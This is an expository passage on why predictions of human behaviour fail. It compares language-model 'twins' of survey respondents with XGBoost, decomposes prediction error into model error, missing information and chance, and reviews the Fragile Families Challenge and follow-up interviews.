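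Twins could still be useful for predicting groups. The mean of the twins' answers differed from the mean of the people's answers by 0.352 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues estimate that this is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten people. The twins are probably a little worse, because the estimate squares the average error instead of averaging the squared errors, which would give a higher number if a few errors were large. Even so, a designer sometimes needs only a rough average, and collecting ten real answers can cost more than running a computer program.

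### Missing information, poor models and chance

A prediction can fail because the model didn't learn the patterns in its data, because the data left out something important, or because the behaviour was partly random. Statisticians can separate the three in theory. Let Y be what happens, X what the model knows, U every relevant fact that it doesn't know, and f(X) its prediction. The average squared error is then the sum of three parts:

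- the average of (f(X) − E[Y | X])², the error from the model, where E[Y | X] is the best prediction anyone could make from X
- the average variance of E[Y | X, U] given X, the error from missing information
- the average variance of Y given both X and U, the error from chance.

Suppose two kinds of seller are equally common and look identical in the records. One kind has an 80 per cent chance of accepting £380,000 and the other has a 20 per cent chance. The best prediction from the records is 50 per cent, but a poorly trained model predicts 60 per cent.

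| Source of error | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The model | (0.6 − 0.5)² | 0.01 |
| Missing information | (0.8 − 0.5)² | 0.09 |
| Chance | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Total | | 0.26 |

Perfect training would lower the error only from 0.26 to 0.25. Finding out which kind of seller she is would lower it to 0.16, and nothing would lower it further. A designer who tests the model sees only the total error. To separate its parts, the designer has to change one thing at a time, for example by using a different model with the same data.

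Peng and colleagues did this with XGBoost, a standard program that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. For each new question, they trained XGBoost on some participants' answers to it and their earlier answers, then used it to predict how the remaining participants would answer. The twins, by contrast, answered without seeing anyone else's answers to the new questions. The comparison covered the 106 outcomes with more than 650 participants.

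Even when trained on 650 people, XGBoost's average correlation stayed below 0.29, which corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation between people. The twins matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, and the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75.

This suggests that the language model missed some patterns in the personal data, but that a better model wouldn't have helped much. Peng and colleagues conclude that the 500 answers contain limited information about how people will respond to the new questions. The comparison only partly supports this, because with over 500 earlier answers per person and just 650 people, XGBoost could easily miss weak patterns that a larger sample would reveal. Its result is therefore only a lower bound on how much information the answers contain.

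XGBoost also can't separate missing information from chance. Asking people the same new questions twice would help, because differences between their two answers can't come from anything permanent about them. But some of those differences might still be predictable with information the model lacks. For example, a seller may answer differently on Tuesday because another bidder called on Monday.

### Predicting how lives turn out

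Social scientists have also tried to predict events that matter more to people than survey answers. Salganik and colleagues described one attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). In the challenge, 160 teams used the same data on about 4,200 American families, which covered each child from birth to age nine and included nearly 13,000 variables. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers tested the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

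The organisers scored predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These were only slightly better than the scores of a simple model that used four variables the organisers had chosen in advance.

So many teams tried different methods on the same data that one badly chosen model can't explain the result. The teams could all have missed the same patterns, though, since a few thousand families are a small sample for 13,000 variables. The challenge also couldn't show whether the remaining error came from facts the survey left out or from chance.

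Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) to look for facts the survey had missed. They distinguish between error that comes from learning imperfectly from limited examples and error that no method could remove, given what the survey recorded. Interviews can uncover events that no questionnaire asked about, such as timely help from a relative. But an explanation that seems obvious afterwards may not predict outcomes, because other children may have had the same help and still got poor grades. Researchers would have to record such help for many families in advance and test whether it improved the predictions.

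Some of the important events happened after the survey ended. A parent's illness when a child is twelve may affect the child's grades at fifteen, but even a better questionnaire couldn't have recorded it for a prediction made when the child was nine. A forecast about the house seller covers a much shorter period, so fewer such events can intervene.
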